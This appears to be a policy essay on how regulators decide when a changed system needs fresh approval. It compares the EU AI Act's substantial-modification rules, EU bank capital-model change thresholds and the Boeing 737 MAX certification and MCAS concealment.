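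The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change control plan already covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a high-risk score now refers to a different group of patients, and Systems B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them.

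An invented example shows how an improvement to A can make C worse. Suppose the update moves 60 elderly patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk class, and 6 of them deteriorate on the ward. With the tight alarm settings for high-risk patients, C catches 90% of such cases, so it would miss 0.6 of the 6 on average. With the looser settings for low-risk patients, it catches 70% and would miss 1.8 on average, three times as many. C would miss more cases even though A's vendor sees better accuracy and C's vendor has changed nothing.

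No vendor has made a substantial modification, because the definition requires a change to the system itself and C has not changed. Two other duties in the Act may help. Vendors must monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers. CERRE considers both duties relevant but leaves open who is responsible for the combination. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification extend to interconnected systems that serve a high-risk purpose together. That settles whether such a chain is high-risk, which nobody doubts here, but not whether it has changed.

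C's vendor could address this by including the expected range of C's inputs, such as the share of patients rated high-risk, in its own assessment. A departure from that range would then trigger a review of C, whatever the cause. The hospital would probably have to measure the inputs, since only it can see all four systems.

### General-purpose models and the one-third rule

General-purpose systems such as chat assistants fit the definition poorly because most of them never had a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline. Their purpose alone can still make them high-risk. A company that builds a tool on top of a chat assistant to filter and rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the underlying model is unchanged. The outcome is less clear when a company gives the assistant to all its staff and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE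 warns that a low threshold here would turn many ordinary users into providers.

The Act regulates the models underneath these systems separately. It requires providers to document their models but, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes, does not specify what kind of modification creates a new one. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of the compute (total number of calculations) used to train the original is presumed to become the provider of a new model.

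A common estimate of training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens,

$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 4.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, so the threshold is $1.4 \times 10^{24}$. A company that retrains the whole model on 4 trillion tokens uses about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ and crosses it. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents uses $4.2 \times 10^{19}$, or 0.001% of the original compute. It would need more than 33,000 times as much data to reach the threshold.

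The main objection to the rule is that its compute threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but greatly alter a model's risks. For example, a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and adds that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original compute without the developer's help. It also cites Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would count fine-tuning, changes to the core architecture and *distillation* (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) as substantial modifications.

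The Commission has a partial answer, because the threshold is only indicative. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a change that uses little compute could still count. But a company below the threshold can easily argue that it is not a provider, and a regulator would have to show otherwise. The Commission deliberately set the threshold high and expects few modifiers to reach it for now. The guidelines are not legally binding either, though the Commission has said that they will guide its enforcement.

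A high threshold is easier to defend in light of the duties that follow from crossing it. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. A rule that covered every fine-tuned chatbot would generate a lot of paperwork, mostly about harmless changes. Still, compute measures the effort behind a modification rather than its effect, which is what matters to the public. Abraham and Bucknall's trigger based on capability tests would measure the effect directly, but it would require running those tests.

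Endal and colleagues, who are compliance professionals, also describe how two companies classified themselves. One sells a platform of GPT-4 chatbots that use the company's own prompts and can access customers' documents. It concluded that it had not become the provider of a general-purpose model. The other, Unique AI, builds AI agents for banks and obtained a legal opinion that for most clients it is a distributor rather than a provider. Both companies bar high-risk uses. Their conclusions may well be correct, but they also show that companies put a lot of thought into staying under the lighter obligations, and that they usually make the judgment themselves.

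### The breadth of the first assessment

CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a "strategic choice" for the provider, because it determines who pays for later assessments. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool could extend its assessment from entry-level jobs to all jobs for an extra €150,000. Ten of its 50 customers will later want the wider use, and without the extension each of them would have to spend €100,000 on its own assessment. The vendor would save €150,000 by keeping its assessment narrow, but those ten customers would spend €1 million in total.

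Informed customers could prevent this. Each faces an expected cost of €20,000, while the wider assessment costs the vendor only €3,000 per customer, so both sides would gain from a broader product at a higher price. But customers have to realise when they buy that a later change of use could make them providers, and a retailer with no AI lawyers may not realise this.

Providers may also be tempted to do the opposite, describing the purpose and the planned changes very broadly and testing them little. For most Annex III systems, the first outsider to read the plan may be a national market surveillance authority, which polices products after sale, and perhaps only after a complaint. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but how much they deter will depend on how often the authorities check.

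Providers also have some control over when a change legally takes place. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A vendor that sends a tenth of real job applications through an updated model to compare the results might be testing a new version, or it might already have deployed a modified one. The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under a procedure that requires a testing plan and the informed consent of the people involved, but a vendor that regards its trial as ordinary development has no reason to use that procedure.

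### Older systems and the reward for standing still

Article 111(2) creates a stronger incentive to call changes minor. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before their starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the date can go on selling units of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

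Admitting a significant change therefore burdens the provider of an old system much more than the provider of a new one. The provider of an assessed system may need to repeat only the tests that the change affects. The provider of an old system has to meet every high-risk requirement at once, including a first conformity assessment of parts that have worked the same way for years. Compliance could cost more than a modest improvement brings in, even if the improvement would make the system fairer or safer. The provider can avoid that cost by skipping the improvement or describing it as something less than a change of design.

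That description will be hard to check. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, meaning one not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment. These systems never had that assessment, so somebody will have to reconstruct the baseline from whatever records the provider kept. Requiring providers to file a dated description of the design before the rules start to apply would be a simple safeguard.

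The case for the exemption is that companies built these systems lawfully under earlier rules, and making every system comply on the same day would be expensive and might take useful products off the market. Setting an end date to the exemption for every system, as the Act does for those used by public authorities, would have addressed most of that concern and removed much of the incentive to leave old systems unchanged.

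### The postponement of 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Until the new dates, the law does not treat any system as high-risk, so the rule on substantial modification does not apply to any system.

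The Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that a lack of technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company can fairly complain about having to meet an accuracy requirement when there is no agreed way to measure accuracy.

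The revision looks worse by the signs of rationalising described earlier. It loosened the rule, came as the deadline approached, and was justified by the cost of complying rather than by any finding that high-risk systems were less dangerous than lawmakers had thought. In its favour, the decision-makers had no product to ship and made the decision in public over about eight months. They also chose fixed dates over the Commission's original proposal to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards.

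The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable even though the Commission had not requested standards for them. Providers could use a code of practice instead. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests three weeks later. Missing standards therefore did not have to cause a delay, although the high-risk rules cover many more companies and a much wider range of products, and nobody had a comparable code ready for them.

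The amendment did not change the definition of substantial modification or the rule on who becomes a provider. It postponed the original cut-off of 2 August 2026 by sixteen months, and the cut-off also determines which systems Article 111(2) protects. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 now falls outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design stays broadly the same, which could be many years.

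Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved. Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that if companies conclude the next deadline will also move, fewer of them will prepare, and in late 2027 lawmakers will again hear that industry isn't ready. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement. The standards bodies and the Commission could probably do the most to keep the new dates from slipping by finishing their own work early.

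### The missing guidelines

The Commission also plans guidelines on substantial modification, which its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed among the documents it would develop during 2026. In June CERRE still described them as forthcoming, and no draft seems to have appeared by early December. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission released its draft of the related guidelines, on which systems are high-risk, on 19 May, after missing a February deadline.

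CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not count, as European guidance on medical software already does. It also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products with an almost identical definition. The test in that draft is whether a software update opens new routes of attack or makes known risks more likely or more harmful, and the draft works through examples of updates that do and do not meet it.

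CERRE also argues that the definition should normally exclude routine updates, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series, and they would presumably benefit from a high threshold. The argument is still reasonable, and CERRE pairs it with the periodic check on accumulated changes, which those members may like less. Providers preparing for December 2027 have to decide how much their first assessment should cover without knowing which later changes the Commission will count as substantial.

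## Bank capital models: numerical thresholds for model changes

AI providers in the European Union are still waiting for guidelines on substantial modification, but the EU's large banks have had a detailed list of material changes, including percentage thresholds, since 2014. The list applies to the statistical models that banks use to estimate how likely borrowers are to default.

These estimates affect how much *capital* a bank must have, meaning money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The usual requirement is 8% of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating counts in full. A bank allowed to use its own models enters its estimate of the borrower's probability of default into a formula instead. *The Limits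 of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) calculates that a €100 million loan needs about €6.1 million of capital if the bank estimates that probability at 0.54%, but only €5.2 million if it estimates 0.38%. The lower estimate lets the bank lend more with the same capital, or pay more to shareholders, even if the borrower is no safer.

### Approval, advance notice and the yearly report

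A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to one of these models. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets out which changes are material and what the bank must do about other changes. The regulation applies to each *rating system*, which is a model for one type of loan together with its data and procedures.

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
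|---|---|
| Cuts the whole group's risk-weighted assets for credit risk by 1.5%, or those of the rating system by 15%, or appears on the list of material changes | Obtain approval first |
| Cuts the rating system's risk-weighted assets by 5%, or appears on a second list | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Any other change | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

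The list of material changes includes those that could matter a great deal even if they barely affect the total today, such as a new definition of default, a different modelling approach or the use of a model in another business unit. A few entries apply only if the effect is "significant", and the bank decides how to measure that and where to set the threshold. The bank also makes the initial classification of every change, but it must choose the stricter category when in doubt. The supervisor can use the two months' notice to reclassify a change as material.

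The bank measures the effect of a change by running the old and new versions of the model on the same loans at the same date, so growth or shrinkage in its lending doesn't affect the result. Unlike the one-third compute rule for general-purpose AI models, this comparison measures the effect directly.

The two approval thresholds interact. If a rating system accounts for a share $s$ of the group's risk-weighted assets, the bank needs approval once a change cuts that system's own total by

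$$\min\left(15\%,\ \frac{1.5\%}{s}\right).$$

The limit is 15% for a system that makes up 5% of the group but only 3% for one that makes up half of it, so the bank has the least room to change the models that matter most to its overall safety.

### Why only falls count

Both approval thresholds and the 5% notice threshold apply only to falls in measured risk. A change that doubles a model's risk-weighted assets does not need prior approval under these thresholds, although it may still be on one of the lists. This makes sense because a bank gains when its measured risk falls. A supervisor with limited staff can concentrate on the changes a bank is tempted to make, and a bank that finds it has underestimated its risks can correct the error quickly.

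The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, wants to extend the idea to the tests that banks run on their own models. Under its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), a bank would have to give notice before removing a test or lowering a pass mark, but could make a test stricter and report that afterwards. Some banks had pointed out that requiring advance notice for stricter tests gives them a reason to delay those tests. An AI developer could similarly require a review before loosening a safety filter but only a log entry for tightening one.

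A one-sided threshold still has a weakness because it applies to a net total. If a new version of the model cuts risk-weighted assets for one group of borrowers by €2 billion and raises them for another by €1.2 billion, the bank reports a fall of €0.8 billion. The bank then has a reason to lend more to the first group and less to the second, so the eventual fall could be much larger than reported.

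### One reduction in three steps

Suppose a banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which €10 billion come from its model for small-business loans. A new version of the model would cut that to €8.6 billion and free €112 million of capital. The fall is 14% for the model, just under the 15% threshold, and 0.7% for the group, well under the 1.5% threshold. The bank doesn't need approval, but it has to give two months' notice because the model's fall is more than 5%.

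Now suppose the bank makes the reduction in three steps of 4.9% each. The total goes from €10 billion to €9.51 billion, then to €9.04 billion, and ends at

$$10 \times (1 - 0.049)^3 \approx 8.6.$$

The bank ends up in the same place, but no step reaches 5%. Unless one of the steps is on a list, the bank can make all three and tell the supervisor at the end of the year. Three cuts of 14% would lower the total to €6.4 billion, a fall of 36%, without any of them reaching the threshold for approval. This is possible because the baseline moves with every step, as with the intensive-care alarm.

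One sentence in the 2014 regulation forbids splitting a material change into several less material ones, but the regulation doesn't define when separate changes count as one. Under the EBA's draft, a bank would have to assess modifications of the same rating system together if it makes them at the same time or if they are of the same nature. For example, if a bank adopts a new way of counting what it recovers from collateral, and applies it first to one type of collateral and later to others, that is a single change.

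A bank can legally avoid this in two ways. If a change takes more than a year to introduce, the bank may split it and test each part against the thresholds separately, provided that splitting it makes the work more efficient and the bank notifies the supervisor of its plan. The draft also lets a bank make modifications of different natures at different times without adding them up. If the three steps in the example were a data correction in March, a new risk factor in July and a recalibration in November, the bank could reasonably, and perhaps correctly, call them three changes.

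A change that affects several rating systems also counts separately for each one. If it cuts the group's risk-weighted assets by 1% through each of three models, the total falls by 3%, twice the 1.5% threshold, but no single model reaches the threshold. The EBA considered adding the effects together but decided against it, mainly to spare banks the extra work.

To enforce a rule against splitting, a supervisor needs a dated record of every change, however small, with its purpose and its effect on risk-weighted assets. The 2014 regulation provides most of this, because even a notification after the fact must include the rationale, the implementation date and, where applicable, the numerical effect. It requires version numbers only with applications for approval. The EBA's draft would add a breakdown of the effects of bundled changes and an independent internal check of how the bank classified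 each change. But its list of required documents leaves out both the implementation date and the version numbers, although a supervisor looking for a series of small steps needs to know their order.

A cumulative test would be simpler to enforce, because nobody would have to decide whether two changes were of the same nature. The bank would run the last approved version and the current one on today's loans, and it would need approval once the total fall since the last approval reached 15%. The bank would have to keep the old version working, and years of good-faith maintenance would sometimes trigger a review, but these drawbacks seem acceptable.

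### Fewer changes that need approval

The EBA's draft keeps the 1.5%, 15% and 5% thresholds and shortens the list of material changes. Adding a risk factor, or recalibrating a model after improving its data, would usually require only advance notice unless the change crossed a numerical threshold. A switch from a simple linear model to a neural network would still need approval whatever its effect on capital. The EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's cover note *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The Commission must endorse the draft before it becomes law, and doesn't seem to have done so by early December.

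The EBA's reason is that supervisors could not keep up. Banks told it that approval had sometimes taken several years. The queue delayed repairs to faulty models and left supervisors little time to investigate problems that no bank had raised. Banks wanted the numbers to be the main trigger. The EBA agreed only in part, because it calculated that relying on the numbers alone would have removed about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years. Those changes had needed approval without crossing any numerical threshold. The EBA considered that reduction too large, partly because a redesigned model may not show its effect on capital until a recession.

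The revision loosens the rule and is justified largely by the cost of complying, and both are warning signs. But the EBA has no model of its own to get approved, it draws on ten years of experience, and long approval queues are also a risk if they keep bad models in use. More evidence would have strengthened its case. The EBA calls its impact assessment largely qualitative and gives no figure for how often supervisors found faults in the kinds of change that would no longer need approval.

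Two details give banks more discretion than the percentages suggest. Some banks asked the EBA to set a common level at which a change in the definition of default becomes significant. The EBA specified the ratio to use, the number of reclassified borrowers or loans divided by the number of defaults before the change, but let each bank choose its own limit because portfolios differ so much. The draft also lets a bank revise its internal policy on material changes and notify the supervisor afterwards, whereas the 2014 regulation requires notice beforehand. Of the five questions for any regime, the answer on who may change the rule is therefore less reassuring here than the answer on the trigger.

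The EBA was firmer about machine learning. Some banks warned that treating every recalibration as a model change would discourage them from using frequently updated models. The EBA replied that credit risk is not supposed to change quickly, so a model's parameters should generally be stable, and that any update to the version used to set capital has to follow the model change rules. Unlike the FDA, whose change plans make frequent retraining easier, the EBA would rather banks didn't retrain often.

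### Evidence that reported risk follows incentives

Germany introduced model-based capital rules in 2007, and Behn and colleagues used the gradual rollout as a natural experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach, moving their loans over one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, a company could have a loan from one bank whose estimate of the company's default risk determined its capital requirement, and a loan from another whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they determined capital requirements.

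The estimates were also too low compared with actual default rates. Among the quarter of model-based loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks charged *higher* interest on the loans for which they reported less risk, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported. Behn and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation, that the bank whose model gives a company the lowest risk estimate may offer the best terms and win the loan, so banks end up holding the loans whose risk their models underestimate. They think the interest rates are evidence that this doesn't fully explain the low estimates.

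For change thresholds, the most important finding is that the bias came from new loans. Banks could not alter an approved model without permission, and their estimates for existing customers did not fall significantly when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that the inputs changed, since some, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters of opinion. If a loan officer rates managers more generously, the model gives lower estimates of default even though it has not changed. The bank then has no model change to report, and comparing the model before and after would show no difference.

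In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates of 15 banks that had shares in the same large loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap in default probability between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%. The pattern also held within each bank over time, which suggests that it was not simply because weak banks are less cautious. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, where there is less public information to check an estimate against. Because the benchmark is other banks' estimates, the comparison shows that estimates vary with capital but not which bank was right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their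 capital requirements.

Banks estimate their trading risk separately, as a *value-at-risk*, a daily loss that they should rarely exceed. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014) counted how often banks' losses exceeded these estimates. In this first draft of the study, a one-standard-deviation fall in a bank's equity led to three times as many of these exceptions in the following quarter.

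The rule for trading risk has a trigger that doesn't depend on anybody changing a model. The capital charge is the value-at-risk times a multiplier. According to slides by Begley and colleagues, the multiplier is 3.00 for a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year, 3.40 for five, and rises to 4.00 for ten or more. Such a trigger would catch biased inputs as well as a biased model, but the penalty is limited. If the true value-at-risk is $V$, an honest bank's charge is $3V$. A bank that understates it by a share $u$ has a charge of at most $4(1-u)V$, which is less than $3V$ whenever $u$ is above 25%. Above that level, the multiplier alone can't make understatement unprofitable, and the supervisor has to step in. Understatement also lowers the charge at once, while the multiplier rises only after the exceptions occur, which suits a bank that is short of capital now.

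Checking outcomes is harder for loans because defaults are rare. If 200 loans each have a true default probability of 0.53% and default independently, about a third of years will have no defaults, and in those years an estimate of 0.06% will look accurate. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because they had data on many banks, while supervisors generally examine one model at a time.

None of the three studies tests the thresholds in the 2014 regulation. Their data end before it took effect, and they examine banks' reported estimates rather than their model changes. They establish a motive and show that banks can lower reported risk without changing their models, but they don't show whether banks also split or trim model changes to avoid approval. Supervisors could find out fairly easily, since banks already report the estimated effect of their changes. If banks are avoiding the thresholds,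 noticeably more changes should fall just below 5% and 15% than just above.

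## The Boeing 737 MAX: a changed aircraft certified as a variant

A European bank that changes a capital model has to tell its supervisor, if only in a yearly report, and American aircraft makers have to show design changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the officials whose decision depended on one change to the Boeing 737 MAX never learned of it. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a faulty sensor on each aircraft set off MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it.

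### When a changed aircraft must meet current standards

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A maker that alters the design can apply to amend the certificate instead of seeking a new one. The FAA's rules then determine whether the altered aircraft has to meet today's safety standards or only the older ones. The FAA tightened these rules in June 2000, explaining that it was seeing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones (FAA, 2000). Small changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product", according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). This accumulation has the same effect as splitting a large change into small ones, even if nobody intended it.

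The eCFR's current *Designation of applicable regulations* (14 CFR 21.101) requires a change and the areas it affects to meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The maker can use older standards if the FAA finds the change is not "significant". A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. In other cases the FAA considers the change together with all relevant earlier ones, as a cumulative test for bank models would.

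The FAA can excuse even a significant change from meeting a current standard in a particular area if it finds that complying would be "impractical" or would not contribute materially to safety. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate only for changes so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again.

The MAX crossed the main threshold. Boeing's application listed 201 differences from the previous model, the 737 NG, and in July 2012 the FAA found the new aircraft to be a "significant product level change". (After the crashes, the FAA's website described the differences as minor.) But an amended certificate covers only the change and the areas it affects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of regulators from several countries and NASA experts, found that the FAA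 had followed the rule. In the passages the House committee quotes, the panel judged that the process worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects or how pilots would cope. The FAA adds up past changes to decide whether a change is significant, but nobody then has to test the aircraft as a whole.

It is unclear whether a new certificate would have made the MAX safer. The experts interviewed by a Department of Transportation committee said it would not, while a Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". Both had a point, because a new certificate would have forced Boeing to fit modern cockpit alerts but would not necessarily have helped the FAA understand MCAS better if Boeing had described it the same way.

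### The price of simulator training

A different part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to the next. It compares the two versions and assigns a training level from A to E. Pilots can complete Level B on a computer or tablet in a few hours, while Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator.

Boeing wanted no more than Level B for the MAX. In early 2011 it was leaning towards a completely new aircraft, but then American Airlines warned that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. An industry analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and that fitting new engines to the 737 would cost about $3 billion. The modified 737 would also be easier to sell to airlines whose pilots could fly it without simulator training.

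In December 2011, a month before applying to the FAA, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer. Boeing promised to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new versions interchangeably "due to any reason". It also agreed to pay for extra training if the FAA required simulators or more than ten hours of instruction. The House committee says Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million under the $1 million clause. That figure seems to include 34 delivered aircraft, 246 on firm order and 115 that Southwest had an option to buy. Without the options, it would be $280 million.

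Boeing estimated that avoiding simulator training saved it $243.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the January 2021 settlement of a criminal charge against the company. The ratings agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the saving equaled the profit on about 16 to 20 aircraft, when Boeing had more than 3,600 orders by the time the FAA certified the MAX. Losing sales to Airbus was probably a bigger commercial risk than losing that saving.

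The Southwest contract was the wrong kind of precommitment because it penalized Boeing if the FAA later decided that pilots needed simulator training. The temptation to avoid that decision also grew as the launch approached. In February 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who led its dealings with the training evaluators, warned that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators. Even in January 2020, American had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots who flew the 737. With five sessions a day and two pilots in each, training them all would take 420 days. A simulator requirement would have been much less disruptive in 2012, when Boeing and the airlines could have ordered more simulators.

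### How MCAS grew

The MAX's engines were too large for the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose tend to rise in a wind-up turn, a tight, fast corkscrew that test pilots fly for certification but passengers should never experience. Pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but the FAA requires a smooth response. Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

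Boeing then added MCAS, which moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The system relied on one sensor at a time to measure the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An earlier version on a military tanker used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could override that version by pulling back on the stick.

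In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would typically react in about four seconds. It recorded the slower response in several internal documents but did not tell the FAA about it, and no specific rule required it to.

Boeing then made the system much stronger because test pilots had found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The programme's two most senior leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016.

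| | Original design | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Smooth handling in high-speed wind-up turns | Also better handling near a stall at low speed |
| Speed range | Mach 0.6 to 0.8 | Mach 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Maximum movement of the stabiliser | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The new speed range covered nearly all of normal flight, including take-off and landing, and the maximum movement was about four times as large. Neither of the FAA's thresholds was designed to detect such a change, because both compared the MAX with the 737 NG, and this change was between two versions of the MAX design that the FAA had not yet certified. The people assessing the earlier version would learn of the change only if somebody told them.

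### Who learned of the redesign

Boeing told the FAA staff checking the aircraft's airworthiness about the MCAS redesign, but not the training evaluators, who worked in a separate group with its own managers. Boeing admits this in its agreement with the Department of Justice. In June 2015, its employees had told the evaluators that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. On the morning of the redesign meeting, the chief technical pilot asked the evaluators for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and an FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

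In August 2016 the evaluators provisionally chose Level B. According to the chief technical pilot, their approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". This was a sensible threshold, but the evaluators depended on Boeing to tell them if it made such a change.

Three months later, the pilot noticed MCAS working at low speed while flying a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. In the agreement, Boeing accepts that both men then deliberately kept the information from the evaluators. A week after the simulator session, the pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the draft training report, saying it worked outside normal flight. The final report, published in July 2017, required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The evaluators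 learned of the system's wider range after the Lion Air crash.

The airworthiness staff received more of the facts, but piecemeal. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speed. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual certification question. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control that pilots use to raise the nose. None of the MAX programme's 88 issue papers was specifically on MCAS.

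The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In December 2016 it also delegated approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis, which it had until then kept for itself. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the review panel found "undue pressures" on the employees doing this work.

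The main weakness was that Boeing, which would pay for a stricter finding, made many of the judgments and supplied the facts for the rest. The case does not show that thresholds are useless, or that Boeing should have had no part in certification, since its engineers knew the aircraft best. The FAA could have cheaply reduced its dependence on Boeing by requiring its own airworthiness staff to tell the training evaluators about every change to the flight controls, and by treating a provisional training decision as void until somebody had checked it against the final design.

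### What Boeing and others dispute

The Justice Department agreement is the firmest evidence about the training decision, because Boeing accepted its statement of facts as true. The House report is broader but more contested. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

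One dispute is about how Boeing described MCAS. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, if employees emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the 737's existing Speed Trim system. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA's interests approved the plan. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system from regulators and that calling it part of Speed Trim was technically accurate. The remaining dispute is mostly about emphasis and motive, though the minutes are fairly damaging to Boeing on motive.

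Boeing also says that it told the FAA about the redesign many times, and that FAA staff saw the expanded system working on test flights. These claims do not contradict its admission about the training evaluators. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash, which the agency never finalised, found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The committee saw this result as a sign that the rules themselves were too weak.

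People also disagree about who was responsible. The Department of Justice attributed the deception to two pilots and found that senior management had not facilitated it. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022. Boeing's admissions bound the company but did not prove his guilt. The House committee puts more weight on pressure throughout the programme. It cites a 2013 email in which the MAX's chief engineer linked MCAS to the risk of missing Level B. He later told the committee's staff that he did not recall MCAS being a concern. Both he and the programme's general manager said they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract. Perhaps nobody senior needed to order a deception, because motivated reasoning can lead people to the answer they know a programme needs.

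The evaluators might not have required simulator training even if they had known about the redesign. In May 2015 they believed that several other systems would require it, yet they settled on Level B. More training might not have saved the two aircraft either, but there is some evidence that knowing what to do helped. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. In January 2020 Boeing itself recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

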